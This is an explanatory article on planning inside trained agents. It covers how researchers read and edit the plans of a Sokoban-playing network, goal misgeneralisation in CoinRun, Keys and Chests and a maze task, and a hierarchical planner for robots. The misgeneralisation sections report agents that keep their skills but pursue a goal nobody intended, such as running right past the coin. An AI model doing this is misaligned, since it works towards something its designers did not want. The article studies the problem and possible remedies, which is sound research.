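In Sokoban, a player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull. A box in a corner is therefore stuck, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target.

Some traps are harder to see. Suppose a corridor's only entrance is a target square with a box right beside it, and a second box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target takes one move and earns an immediate reward, but it blocks the corridor, so the player can never reach the other box. The player has to push the near box out of the way first. Feedback like a thermostat's doesn't help here, because by the time the mistake has a measurable effect, no action can undo it.

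### Three layers, run three times

The network is called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers in memory for every square of the board, forming 32 board-sized grids called channels. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers on that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. A shortcut also spreads a summary of each layer to all squares. Before every move, the network runs through its three layers three times, then outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the position's value. Its memory carries over to the next move.

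Training was model-free. The network received 1 point for each box it pushed onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It lost 1 point for each box it pushed off a target and a small amount for every step.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, reasoning that a planner should cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from fairly little data and do better with more time to think. The DRC solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. A large ResNet, a common type of network without memory, solved 96%, and an agent that simulated possible futures with a learned model solved 84%. A DRC trained on levels with four boxes lost only 3.5% of its performance on levels with seven. The DRC also did better with more time to think, solving about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when the researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps before its first move.

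Explicit search still solved more of the hardest levels. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% of them but took ten hours, while a deeper DRC solved 80% in under 48 minutes.

These results suggest that the player plans, but a large stock of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. Ruling that out required examining the player's internal computations.

### Reading the plan

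*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Unlike most definitions in reinforcement learning, this one doesn't require a separate world model.

They guessed that a network with a board-shaped memory would store its plan square by square, so they looked for two pieces of information at each square. One is the direction from which the player will next step onto the square. The other is the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right, or never if the player won't do so again. The correct value depends on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could fill it in only after the agent had finished the level.

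To look for this information, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. The smallest probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for one square. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the board itself. The table gives the scores for the four directions, using the network's second layer. The score combines the share of the probe's arrows that are correct with the share of the real arrows it finds. A perfect score is 1.

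| Probe's task | Network, one square | Board, one square | Network, 3×3 patch | Board, 3×3 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next box push | 0.91–0.93 | 0–0.31 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.40–0.42 |
| Direction of the player's next approach | 0.82–0.83 | 0–0.23 | 0.86–0.87 | 0.33–0.35 |

A probe that receives one square of the board has almost no information about the rest of the level, so it was bound to do badly. Comparing the two network columns is more informative. Adding the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, which means the network had already gathered the relevant information and stored it at the square concerned.

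The DRC's plan is more like a map than the ordered sequence of steps that STRIPS gave Shakey. It gives the direction in which a box will leave each square, but not when. When Bush and colleagues tried to read off the agent's actions up to ten steps ahead, much larger probes did only modestly better on the network than on the board.

The arrows also take time to appear. The researchers gave the agent 15 extra runs through its layers by making it wait for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, and the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved over those runs. In levels like the corridor example, longer corridors required more waiting. The agent solved at least half of the levels with a corridor of length 2 without waiting, but it needed two waiting steps to reach that rate at length 10 and three at length 14. During the wait, the arrows grew backwards from the far end of the corridor,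 and the plan for the near box changed once they reached the entrance.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the DRC sometimes gains time to plan by walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Most of these circles begin within the first five steps of a level, when a wrong push does the most damage. The plan improved by about 1 percentage point per step during the circles, versus 0.6 at comparable moments outside them. Forcing the DRC to wait for six steps eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. Tileworld agents could lose their target while they deliberated, but a Sokoban board stays the same while the DRC circles, so the only loss is the small penalty per step.

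### Rewriting the plan

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues edited the arrows to see whether the agent's behavior changed. They built 25 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, then rotated and reflected them to make 200. Without edits, the agent takes the short path. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's memory on the squares of the short path, and the pattern for the appropriate direction on the first square of the long one. Another 200 levels offered a short and a long route for a box. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random patterns of similar size.

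| Layer edited | Player's route changed | Same edit, random pattern | Box's route changed | Same edit, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns used as controls worked surprisingly often, though their results varied widely. These levels have only two sensible routes, so a disturbance that steers the agent away from one may well send it down the other. The trained patterns still did much better in nearly every case. The weakest result is for boxes in the first layer, where the gap is about 25 points and the random results varied by 14.

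In another experiment, the agent failed all 200 levels of a set built like the corridor example unless it had time to wait. When the researchers wrote in an arrow that led the player into the corridor, or one that pushed the near box aside, the agent could solve levels of this kind without waiting. This is hard to explain if the arrows are a by-product of decisions the network makes elsewhere.

The effects were weaker on standard hard levels. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the arrow on a single square and checked whether the next move changed to match. Edits to a box's direction worked 49.3% of the time, and edits to the player's direction only 7.1%. Some edits failed because the network tended to ignore those that would have left a box stuck against a wall. When the researchers tried every alternative direction and counted a success if any worked without an obvious trap, the rates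 rose to 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the player. The plan for the boxes clearly controls behaviour, but the evidence for a separate plan of the player's steps was much weaker until researchers used methods other than probes.

### How the network draws a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) showed that many of the arrows can be read without a probe. The network has 96 channels, 32 in each layer. Twenty each stand for pushing a box in one direction. A high number at a square in a "down" channel means that a box there will go down. Ten more channels do the same for the player, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels. The other 37 mark things like target positions or the next move, or have no clear meaning.

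The network produces the routes with its kernels, the small grids of weights it applies at every square. The steps below are a simplified example of how the kernels work on a small board. The real network uses several channels for each direction.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | player | | | |
| **2** | | box | | |
| **3** | | | wall | |
| **4** | | | | target |

The box can go down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes take four pushes.

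1. *Starting.* Kernels that respond to boxes put "down" and "right" on B2. Kernels that respond to targets put "right" on C4 and "down" on D3, because a push from either square would deliver a box to D4.
2. *Extending.* Other kernels copy an arrow to the next square along its direction. Working forwards from the box, they add "down" on B3 and "right" on C2. Working backwards from the target, they add "right" on B4 and "down" on D2. Now both routes are complete. Separate, weaker kernels let a route turn a corner, so the network tends to go straight on until it can't.
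3. *Competing.* B2 still has two arrows, and the box can follow only one. Each direction's channel reduces the others on the same square and strengthens itself. In the network that the researchers studied, "down" reinforces itself slightly more than "right", so it wins the tie and the other route fades.

If C4 is also a wall, the route down from the box still reaches B4 and turns right, but then hits the wall. Walls put negative numbers into the path channels, and the extension kernels that built the route copy these just as they copy positive ones. The negative value spreads back from C4 through B4 and B3 to B2, where it weakens "down" until "right" is stronger and the network abandons the dead end.

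Other kernels copy the box's route into the player's channels, shifted by one square because the player has to stand behind the box. Other channels pick out the player's next step. After each push, the new picture of the board cancels the arrow the box has just used. If two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, long-term channels hold the later arrow until the first box has passed.

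Several experiments support this account. When the researchers erased the path channels' values from the previous step but let the network recompute them from the current board, the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels fell by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels in the same way lowered it by 10.5%. The path channels outnumber the others, but erasing a random 37 of them still lowered it by 41.3%. When the researchers cut the connections through which "down" and "right" compete, both routes stayed active. When they made the negative numbers at a wall positive, the network's route went straight through the wall.

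Editing the channels directly also changed the agent's moves more reliably than using the probes had, succeeding 86.3% of the time for boxes and 53.2% for the player. The old probes had apparently picked up some channels that were only correlated with the plan. This explains part of the poor result for the player's route. The player's channels also have no effect while the player is pushing a box, and the researchers didn't exclude those moments.

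The account also led to a useful prediction about large boards. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, and its routes on a 40×40 board faded out after 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that maintain its memory by a constant, without retraining the network. The arrows then lasted longer, and the agent solved a 40×40 level it had previously failed. A separate small probe had to choose the moves because the original output layer fits only one size of board. The paper's main text gives the constant as 1.4, but its detailed account reports success at 1.2. At 1.4, the plan on a 40×40 board got stuck in a loop.

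### Does the network judge its plans?

The evidence that the DRC forms plans and acts on them is strong, but the evidence that it evaluates them, the remaining part of the criterion, is weaker. For evaluation, Bush and colleagues rely mostly on pictures of individual levels. In some, the arrows first send a box through a passage where the player could never get behind it, then change to a longer route. In others, the arrows first lead two boxes to the same target, then lead one of them to a different target. The researchers also altered levels during play. The network found another route in all five published examples where a new wall blocked its path, but it used the new shortcut in only three of the five where a wall disappeared. The researchers chose these examples and designed many of the boards, so the results don't show how often the network corrects its own mistakes.

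The 2024 study looked for a mechanism that compares whole plans by their expected reward and didn't find one. It concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search in the usual sense of generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest value. The work on kernels helps show that the DRC instead checks whether a route is open, using negative numbers that spread back along the route from walls. A large-scale test on cases from 512 levels supports this. Making the negative number on a neighbouring square positive kept long-term arrows from fading 85.1% of the time, but short-term arrows, which also fade for other reasons, only 48.9% of the time.

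The network usually takes the shorter route, but this seems to be only because a shorter route connects first, not because the network compares lengths. The researchers showed this by starting the network with two partly drawn routes in its memory, of 13 and 7 squares. The network chose the longer route when each lacked two squares, but the shorter one when the longer lacked three. The DRC rejects plans that it predicts will fail, which is enough to meet Bush's criterion, but it ranks the workable ones only by which connects first. MuZero's search is much closer to weighing alternatives.

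The network also has part of a world model. An extension kernel encodes where a box will be after a push, and the negative numbers encode which pushes are impossible. So although Guez and colleagues used model-free training, it is misleading to call the trained network "model-free".

### Other games and other networks

Plans may be unusually easy to find inside a network that plays Sokoban. The game is played on a grid where a push affects only neighbouring squares, and the DRC's memory is also a grid whose squares interact with their neighbours. Boxes and targets are also obvious places to begin a route. A network without this layout might plan in a form that nobody thinks to look for, or not plan at all.

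Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels, extension kernels and competition between routes in four more DRCs that they trained separately, so the results don't depend on a single training run. Some of the results also hold in a different kind of network. Bush and colleagues trained a 24-block ResNet with no memory, and the arrows became more accurate from layer to layer, up to about the tenth for boxes and about the sixteenth for the player. Editing the arrows changed the agent's route. But in two of the four levels they show, the network had no working plan by its tenth layer.

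They had less success with a small version of Pac-Man, where they found little sign of the arrows that had worked for the Sokoban player. After some experimenting, they could read which squares the agent would visit over the next 16 steps, but they report no edits to test whether the agent used this information. Researchers who try enough concepts will eventually find one that a probe can read, so without such edits the result is only a reason to investigate further.

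There is also evidence from a much stronger player, the chess program Leela Chess Zero. Erik Jenner and colleagues reported in 2024 that its network looks ahead. Taufeeque and colleagues say the look-ahead found in chess networks covers a few steps, whereas the Sokoban probes could predict box movements 50 steps in advance. Bush and colleagues point out that Jenner's team didn't investigate whether the chess network plans in a wider sense. Researchers have also found signs of short-range planning inside language models.

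Even for the DRC, the explanation is incomplete. Twenty-one channels have no label, and the researchers can't yet explain when the agent will leave one box halfway and turn to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the chosen route.

### Where the DRC's goal is

The DRC's goal of putting boxes on targets is not stored explicitly but is implicit in the kernels that start a route at every target and every box, and in those that join the routes up. Bush and colleagues found that the network still drew routes from boxes to targets on boards with no player, where nothing could move the boxes, although in some cases the routes later vanished.

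Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as proof that mesa-optimisers exist, meaning learned systems that pursue goals of their own through internal reasoning. This is reasonable if reasoning includes drawing routes and discarding the ones that fail. But "optimiser" suggests a search for the best plan, and the DRC uses the first good route to connect. Although its training reward penalised every step, the values in its path channels don't reflect a route's length. This matters little in Sokoban because the first route to connect is usually the shortest.

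If someone moves a target, the DRC plans a different route over its next few runs, much as Shakey made a new plan when given a new goal formula. But Shakey's operator could also give it a different kind of goal, such as blocking a door with a box. To make the DRC push boxes into corners, someone would have to put targets there, retrain it or edit its kernels.

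## CoinRun: when the learned goal is not the intended one

The Sokoban player learned to put boxes on targets, as its designers intended when they rewarded it for doing so. Training can also produce an agent that is skilled at something nobody intended. The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to collect a coin at the far right, which earns the only reward.

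Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network on 100,000 program-generated levels. The network received only the screen image and learned to reach the coin reliably. The researchers then tested it on levels where the coin was placed at random. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent in unfamiliar conditions keeps its skills but pursues the wrong outcome.

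Counting coins is a poor way to measure this, because an agent that runs right picks up many of them by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, and a simple program that picked randomly among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. They think the gap may exist just because the trained agent avoids monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues compared visible coins with invisible ones and found that agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often, so the sight of the coin may have weakly attracted the agents.

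The CoinRun agent seems to have learned to move right rather than to get to the end of the level. Like Dreamer, it had an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated value during training. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the end wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. But when the researchers made the end wall permeable, the actor kept moving right, through the wall, in all 114 cases. This suggests a different goal from the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which describes the agent as going to the coin's original location.

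### Why reward could not separate the goals

Suppose two policies play CoinRun equally well, except that one heads for the coin and the other heads right. Collecting the coin earns 10.

| Policy | Coin at the right end | Coin off the direct route |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | 10 | 10 |
| Go right | 10 | 0 |

Training adjusts the network's weights to increase reward. The two policies earned the same reward in every training level, so reward could not favour either. Which one the network learned therefore depended on its inductive biases, the kinds of pattern that it and its training method learn most readily. Langosco and colleagues expect a network to learn a substitute goal when that goal uses simpler features than the intended one or is rewarded more often. Going right is plausibly simpler here, since it doesn't require the network to recognise a coin.

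Their "Keys and Chests" game shows the effect of frequent rewards. The agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it already had.

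Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere.

It is a little surprising that 2% was enough, because learning to seek coins brings very little extra reward. If a rightward runner gets 55% of the randomly placed coins by accident, it misses only 0.9% of all the coins in training. The same share might not be enough in other games. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three maze games in which a mouse could pursue either the intended goal or a substitute. In two of the games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished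 the two goals. In the third, about 1% was enough. They also proved that if such levels are rare enough, a policy with the wrong goal can come as close to the highest possible reward as training normally gets.

### Predicting which goal an agent learns

Inductive biases are hard to guess in advance. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used a similar kind of network and found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

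Brown and Young trained agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, often followed by a second coloured shape. They then gave each agent 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first. The choices were fairly consistent, although nothing in training required this. When the researchers scored each object using some of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 89.73% of the others.

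They explain the choices with a simple model in which every colour and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the sum reaches a target. Suppose the target is 4, all values start at 0, and both features rise by the same amount. (In the full model some features rise faster than others, and training on one can change the value of another.)

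| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |

In the last row, the black cross is already worth 2 when the second stage begins, so black and cross rise by only 1 each. If this agent must choose between a red ring and a black ring, it will tend to choose the red one, even though its latest training rewarded reaching something black. Brown and Young found all three effects in the real agents: early values persisted, repeated features grew stronger, and these features limited how much value new ones gained. A model fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of agents with two. This is good evidence that the learned goals follow a pattern, but so far only for one kind of network in small mazes, with a single training run for each sequence of goals.

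### Lost skills and badly written rewards

An agent can also fail in a new level because its skills no longer work there. In CoinRun, such an agent dies or gets stuck. Better skills help with this kind of failure, but they can make the outcome worse when an agent has the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with a learned model but has a biased estimate of reward. If its predictions improve, it plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

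A badly written reward is a different fault, because it lets an agent score well by doing something its designers didn't want. The CoinRun agent's designers rewarded what they wanted and the agent scored badly in the test, so checking the reward function for mistakes would not have revealed the problem. If they had rewarded the agent for moving right, the same behaviour would have earned full reward.

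Goal misgeneralisation also doesn't require the kind of internal planning found in the Sokoban player. Langosco and colleagues point out that their experiments don't show whether the CoinRun agent plans this way.

### The mouse and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse learned to go to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined another network from the same project, trained with the cheese placed anywhere in a 5×5 region at the top right. When they put the cheese outside that region, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes went to the corner, and occasionally reached neither.

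Researchers looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner split. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances, including the walking distance and the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more attracted to cheese that was close in a straight line, even when the walk was equally long, whereas an efficient planner would consider only the walking distance.

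About halfway through, the network has 128 channels like the Sokoban player's, each a 16×16 grid. Mini and colleagues found eleven that had high values wherever the cheese was. To check whether the network used these channels, they replaced their values with those from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese, though they seem to carry some other information too.

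Next, the researchers set one number in channel 55 to +5.5, and the mouse often headed for the matching part of the maze, ignoring the real cheese. This worked best for places near the usual route to the top right. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

The edit changes where the network registers cheese, but the mouse is still attracted to cheese. This is like putting a lamp beside a thermostat's sensor, whereas changing the goal would be more like turning the thermostat's dial.

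Another experiment comes closer to changing how strongly each goal attracts the mouse. The researchers recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted the difference from the network's activity as the mouse moved. The mouse became much less likely to go for the cheese, often acting as if it couldn't see any. Adding a similar pattern for the top right corner made it more likely to go there. Making both changes together produced both effects, which suggests that the two pulls are at least partly separate. But adding the cheese pattern or subtracting the corner pattern did nothing, so each pattern could change the mouse's behavior in only one direction.

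Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals that depend on context. This also complicates the explanation that worked for CoinRun. Going to the corner region didn't earn full reward in this network's training, because the mouse still had to find the cheese once it got there. A tendency to head for the corner from far away, combined with a tendency to head for nearby cheese, would have earned reward in training, but outside training the two could lead the mouse to different places.

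### A goal or a habit?

The CoinRun agent may have a habit of moving right rather than a goal of going right. Psychologists have long studied this distinction in rats. According to *Place vs. Response Learning*, a rat in a plus-shaped maze may learn to make a particular turn, which researchers have traditionally treated as a habit, or to head for a particular place. If the rat then starts from the opposite arm, the same turn takes it away from the food.

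The permeable wall is a test of this kind, and its result supports the objection. An agent trying to reach the end of the level should have stopped at the wall, whereas a habit of moving right would carry it through. The agent does adjust its jumps to each obstacle in a way that keeps it moving right, which meets the modest condition that the thermostat met. But a set of learned reflexes could do this too, much as Allen's lower layers kept it clear of furniture. Under Langosco and colleagues' formal definition, pursuing some reward must explain the behaviour better than a fixed rule does, but they calculated this only for artificial paths on a small grid, not for the CoinRun agent.

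The maze gives better evidence of a goal than CoinRun does. A random maze often forces the mouse to go left or down on its way to the top right, so a habit of moving in one direction wouldn't get it there. An equivalent test for CoinRun would be a level where the only way to the right end begins with a long detour to the left.

Psychologists also use outcome devaluation. They make the food unpleasant, usually by pairing it with an injection that causes illness, and then check whether the rat still runs to it. If it does, they count the running as a habit. Like MuZero, a trained CoinRun network wouldn't respond to a changed reward without more training. Researchers could briefly resume training with the agent starting beside the end wall, and penalise it for touching the wall. They could then start it at the far left and see whether it still ran to the end. An untouched copy of the network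 would provide the comparison that Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, recommend for experiments on machines.

The result would still need careful interpretation. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that goal-directed actions can look like habits if the outcome hasn't lost enough of its value. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, add that establishing a habit requires showing not only insensitivity to devaluation but also that a particular stimulus controls the response. In CoinRun, experimenters could remove parts of the picture one at a time to find out what triggers the running.

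### Ways to reduce the effect

The most direct remedy is to train on more levels that separate the goals, but designers may not know which levels those are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to find them automatically using regret, the gap between what an agent earns in a level and the most that any policy could earn there. An agent that runs to the right has no regret when the coin is at the end and a large regret when it misses a coin in the middle. A second program therefore picks the levels with the highest regret for the agent to train on more.

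In the maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, every version of this method produced the right goal when the two goals differed in only 1% of the levels. The strongest version worked well in all three games even at the smallest share tested, 1 level in 100,000, but it had to be given the best possible score for each level. With a more realistic estimate of that score, one version did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. A program that only chooses among existing levels also can't help if the goals don't differ in any of them.

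Armstrong and colleagues instead used an algorithm, which they haven't made public, to compare images from the old and new CoinRun levels. It produced two guesses about what earned reward: reaching the right end and getting the coin. A person chose the coin, and after more training on that guess the agent got it in 71.70% of the test levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two guesses, without the person's choice, got the coin in 65.42%.

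Agents that use software tools can have a related problem. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can teach them to pick a tool because of a superficial cue in the prompt, even if the task doesn't require it. The effect largely disappeared when the correlation between cue and task fell below about 80%. An extra reward for using tools only when necessary removed the effect, but a language model had to judge when a tool was necessary.

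Abdel Sadek and colleagues still describe goal misgeneralisation as an open problem. Their method assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels that distinguish the intended goal from the learned one, and designers are least likely to have checked it there.

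## Gemini Robotics: a slow planner directing a fast controller

The CoinRun agent could manage with one network because all its decisions were about which way to move next. A robot packing a suitcase makes very different kinds of decisions. It must correct its balance within milliseconds and adjust its grip within a second or so, but it might choose the clothes only once. These decisions also differ in how far ahead they look, from a fraction of a second for balance to perhaps a week for the clothes, since that choice may depend on next week's weather.

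A hierarchical controller splits these decisions between a slower layer, which sets tasks, and a faster layer, which carries them out. This greatly reduces the work of planning. Suppose a job takes two minutes and the robot sends its motors 200 commands a second, or 24,000 in all. Even with two choices for each command, a planner would face 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰ sequences. If it instead chooses between two tasks every eight seconds, it makes 15 choices and faces 2¹⁵ sequences, or 32,768.

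### Options and layers

Researchers in reinforcement learning call a task of this kind an option. In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh defined an option by the states in which it can start, the policy that chooses actions while it runs, and a rule for when it stops. An option for taking a jacket out of a wardrobe might start wherever the robot can reach the open wardrobe. It should stop when the gripper holds the jacket. It should also stop if the jacket falls on the floor, because a policy for taking it off a hanger no longer helps.

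A planner can treat a whole option as a single move. If the option runs for *k* steps, the return from choosing it is

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + … + γ^(*k*−1)*r*ₖ + γ^*k* × value of the state where it stops

For each option, the planner needs to predict only the reward along the way, how long the option takes and where it ends. It does not need to predict the arm's individual movements.

Robot builders reached a similar division in the three-layer architecture, which has a reactive controller, a sequencer and a slow planner. Gat says the controller must finish each calculation quickly enough to keep its feedback loop stable, and the sequencer should normally avoid searching through possible futures. The planner can take so long that the robot changes its behaviour several times before a result arrives. Gat also wants the controller to "fail cognizantly", meaning it should detect when it hasn't done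 its job. Nobody can write a routine that never fails on a real robot, but the layers above can respond to the failures it detects.

NASA's Remote Agent, which controlled the Deep Space 1 spacecraft in May 1999, used a variant of this design. A planner turned mission goals into a schedule, an executive carried it out, and a third program diagnosed faults by comparing sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft. On the second day, the executive failed to switch off the ion engine when the plan required it, although the plan was sound and the engine was working. Two processes inside the executive were each waiting for the other, a deadlock that ground tests had not revealed. Ground controllers ended the run, and the Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives in a second run a few days later.

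### From a trip to London to a gripper command

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 divides the work between two neural networks. One is an orchestrator that plans the job, calls tools such as web search, and checks whether each step has succeeded (Abdolmaleki, Abeyruwan and colleagues, *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, 2025). The other is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The orchestrator treats the action model as another tool and calls it by sending a sentence.

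Suppose a user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for a trip to London. With the user's permission, the orchestrator looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast and decides which clothes are suitable. The request then passes through several levels:

| Where | What it produces |
|---|---|
| User | "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London" |
| Orchestrator | "Pack the rain jacket into the luggage" |
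| Action model, as a written thought | "Pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe" |
| Action model, as a finer thought | "Move the gripper to the left", "close the gripper" |
| Action model, as output | Commands for the robot's movements |

The action model writes its thoughts in ordinary language and adds them to its input before producing a movement. It can also skip the finer thoughts and act directly on a step that takes a few seconds. Abdolmaleki and colleagues found that the robots made more progress on tasks with several steps when this thinking was on. They suggest that thinking splits the hard translation from instruction to movement into two easier ones. Turning "sort the clothes" into "move the gripper towards the clothes" uses the network's general language and image abilities, and turning that short phrase into movement is a simpler skill to learn.

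The London example is only an illustration. In the suitcase task the researchers tested, the instruction named a hat, some socks and a colourful shirt on a hanger, so the robot didn't have to choose clothes for the weather.

### The bottle that slipped

In another run, the action model controlled the humanoid robot Apollo without the orchestrator. The task was to put several objects into a white bag. The model's written thought was at first to pick up a yellow tennis ball. Once the left hand held the ball, the thought changed to putting it in the bag, although no separate program had checked the grasp. Later, a water bottle slipped out of the right hand and landed near the left, and the next thought was to pick it up with the left hand.

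Shakey could also recover from a lost box, but it needed a model of the room, a table of conditions and a program that checked them in order. Here a single network detected the problem and changed the plan. The written thoughts make the recovery easy to follow, but the comparison with and without thinking shows only that writing them helps on average, not that the robot always does what it writes. Researchers could test whether it does by changing "left hand" to "right hand" in the thought and seeing which arm moves, as they did with the Sokoban player's arrows.

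### Where long tasks fail

Abdolmaleki and colleagues compared three versions of the system on eight long tasks, using two kinds of two-armed robot. Some tasks required a web search, such as finding out which ingredients belong in a mushroom risotto. Others required the robot to remember how a desk had looked and restore it, handle soft clothes, or complete nine steps with blocks and a drawer. The robots earned partial credit. In the risotto task, the mushrooms, rice and stock cubes were each worth a quarter of the score, and the last quarter was for avoiding unrelated actions.

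The action model alone reached at most 44% progress, while the full system often came near 80%. In the third version, a general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, replaced the orchestrator that DeepMind had specialised for reasoning about physical scenes. On the more complex tasks, the full system made nearly twice as much progress as this version. The researchers also sorted the failures of the two versions that had an orchestrator:

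| Failure | What went wrong | General-purpose orchestrator | Specialised orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The plan or an instruction was wrong | 25.5% | 9% |
| Success detection | A step ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Action | The action model didn't complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | | 44.5% | 22% |

With the general-purpose orchestrator, more than half of the failures were planning failures, in which it asked for the wrong thing. Better motor control can't correct these mistakes, because a robot "may execute the wrong subtask perfectly" (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2026, *τ0-VLA*). The specialised orchestrator reduced planning failures by 16.5 points, which was nearly three quarters of the total improvement. With it, planning and action were equally common causes of failure.

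Action failures also fell, from 13% to 9%, although both versions used the same action model. Some of the general-purpose model's instructions may have been correct but hard to carry out. Chance could also explain a difference of that size. The three categories probably aren't independent, since a planner with better information about what its robot can do will give fewer instructions that the robot fails to carry out.

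Success detection caused the fewest failures, but long tasks depend on it. If each of nine steps works 90% of the time, a robot that never notices a failure completes the job 39% of the time, compared with 91% for a robot that notices every failure and can retry each step once. The detector can also fail as Shakey's model did. If it counts the jacket as packed while a sleeve still hangs out of the suitcase, the orchestrator moves on and nothing sends the robot back.

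### What the link between the layers needs

In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) varied the parts of such systems one at a time, mostly in simulation. They treat each instruction from the planner much like an option, with the action model as its policy and a rule that returns control to the planner. An option also has a set of states where it can start, but their control loop has no counterpart to this, so the planner can issue any instruction at any moment, including one that the robot can't carry out from its current state.

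In long simulated tasks, the action model succeeded 25% of the time when it received the whole instruction at once. Adding a simple planner raised this to 41%, and the best combination of parts raised it to 67%. The simple planner made no difference in short tasks. The best simulated version also received exact data about which objects were touching, so Hu and colleagues tested a version without that data on a real robot. The robot had to put fruit on plates of matching colours. The action model alone placed 3 of 15 fruits correctly, the simple hierarchy placed 9, and the improved hierarchy placed 12.

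The stopping rule mattered in long tasks. A success detector worked well even when it made a moderate number of mistakes. Having the planner predict how long each instruction would take worked worst, probably because the action model's movements vary too much between attempts. A fixed timer is a reasonable substitute for the detector if it returns control to the planner every four to eight seconds. But these experiments used static scenes and assumed that delays didn't matter, and a timer would work less well in a busy kitchen.

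Hu and colleagues found that planners did much better when they reasoned before answering, but that a larger planner was hardly better than a small one. The second finding seems to conflict with the eight-task comparison, in which the choice of planner halved the failures. However, their planners normally received a written description of the scene that included which objects were touching. This may have made up for weak spatial perception, one of the abilities DeepMind had specialised its orchestrator for.

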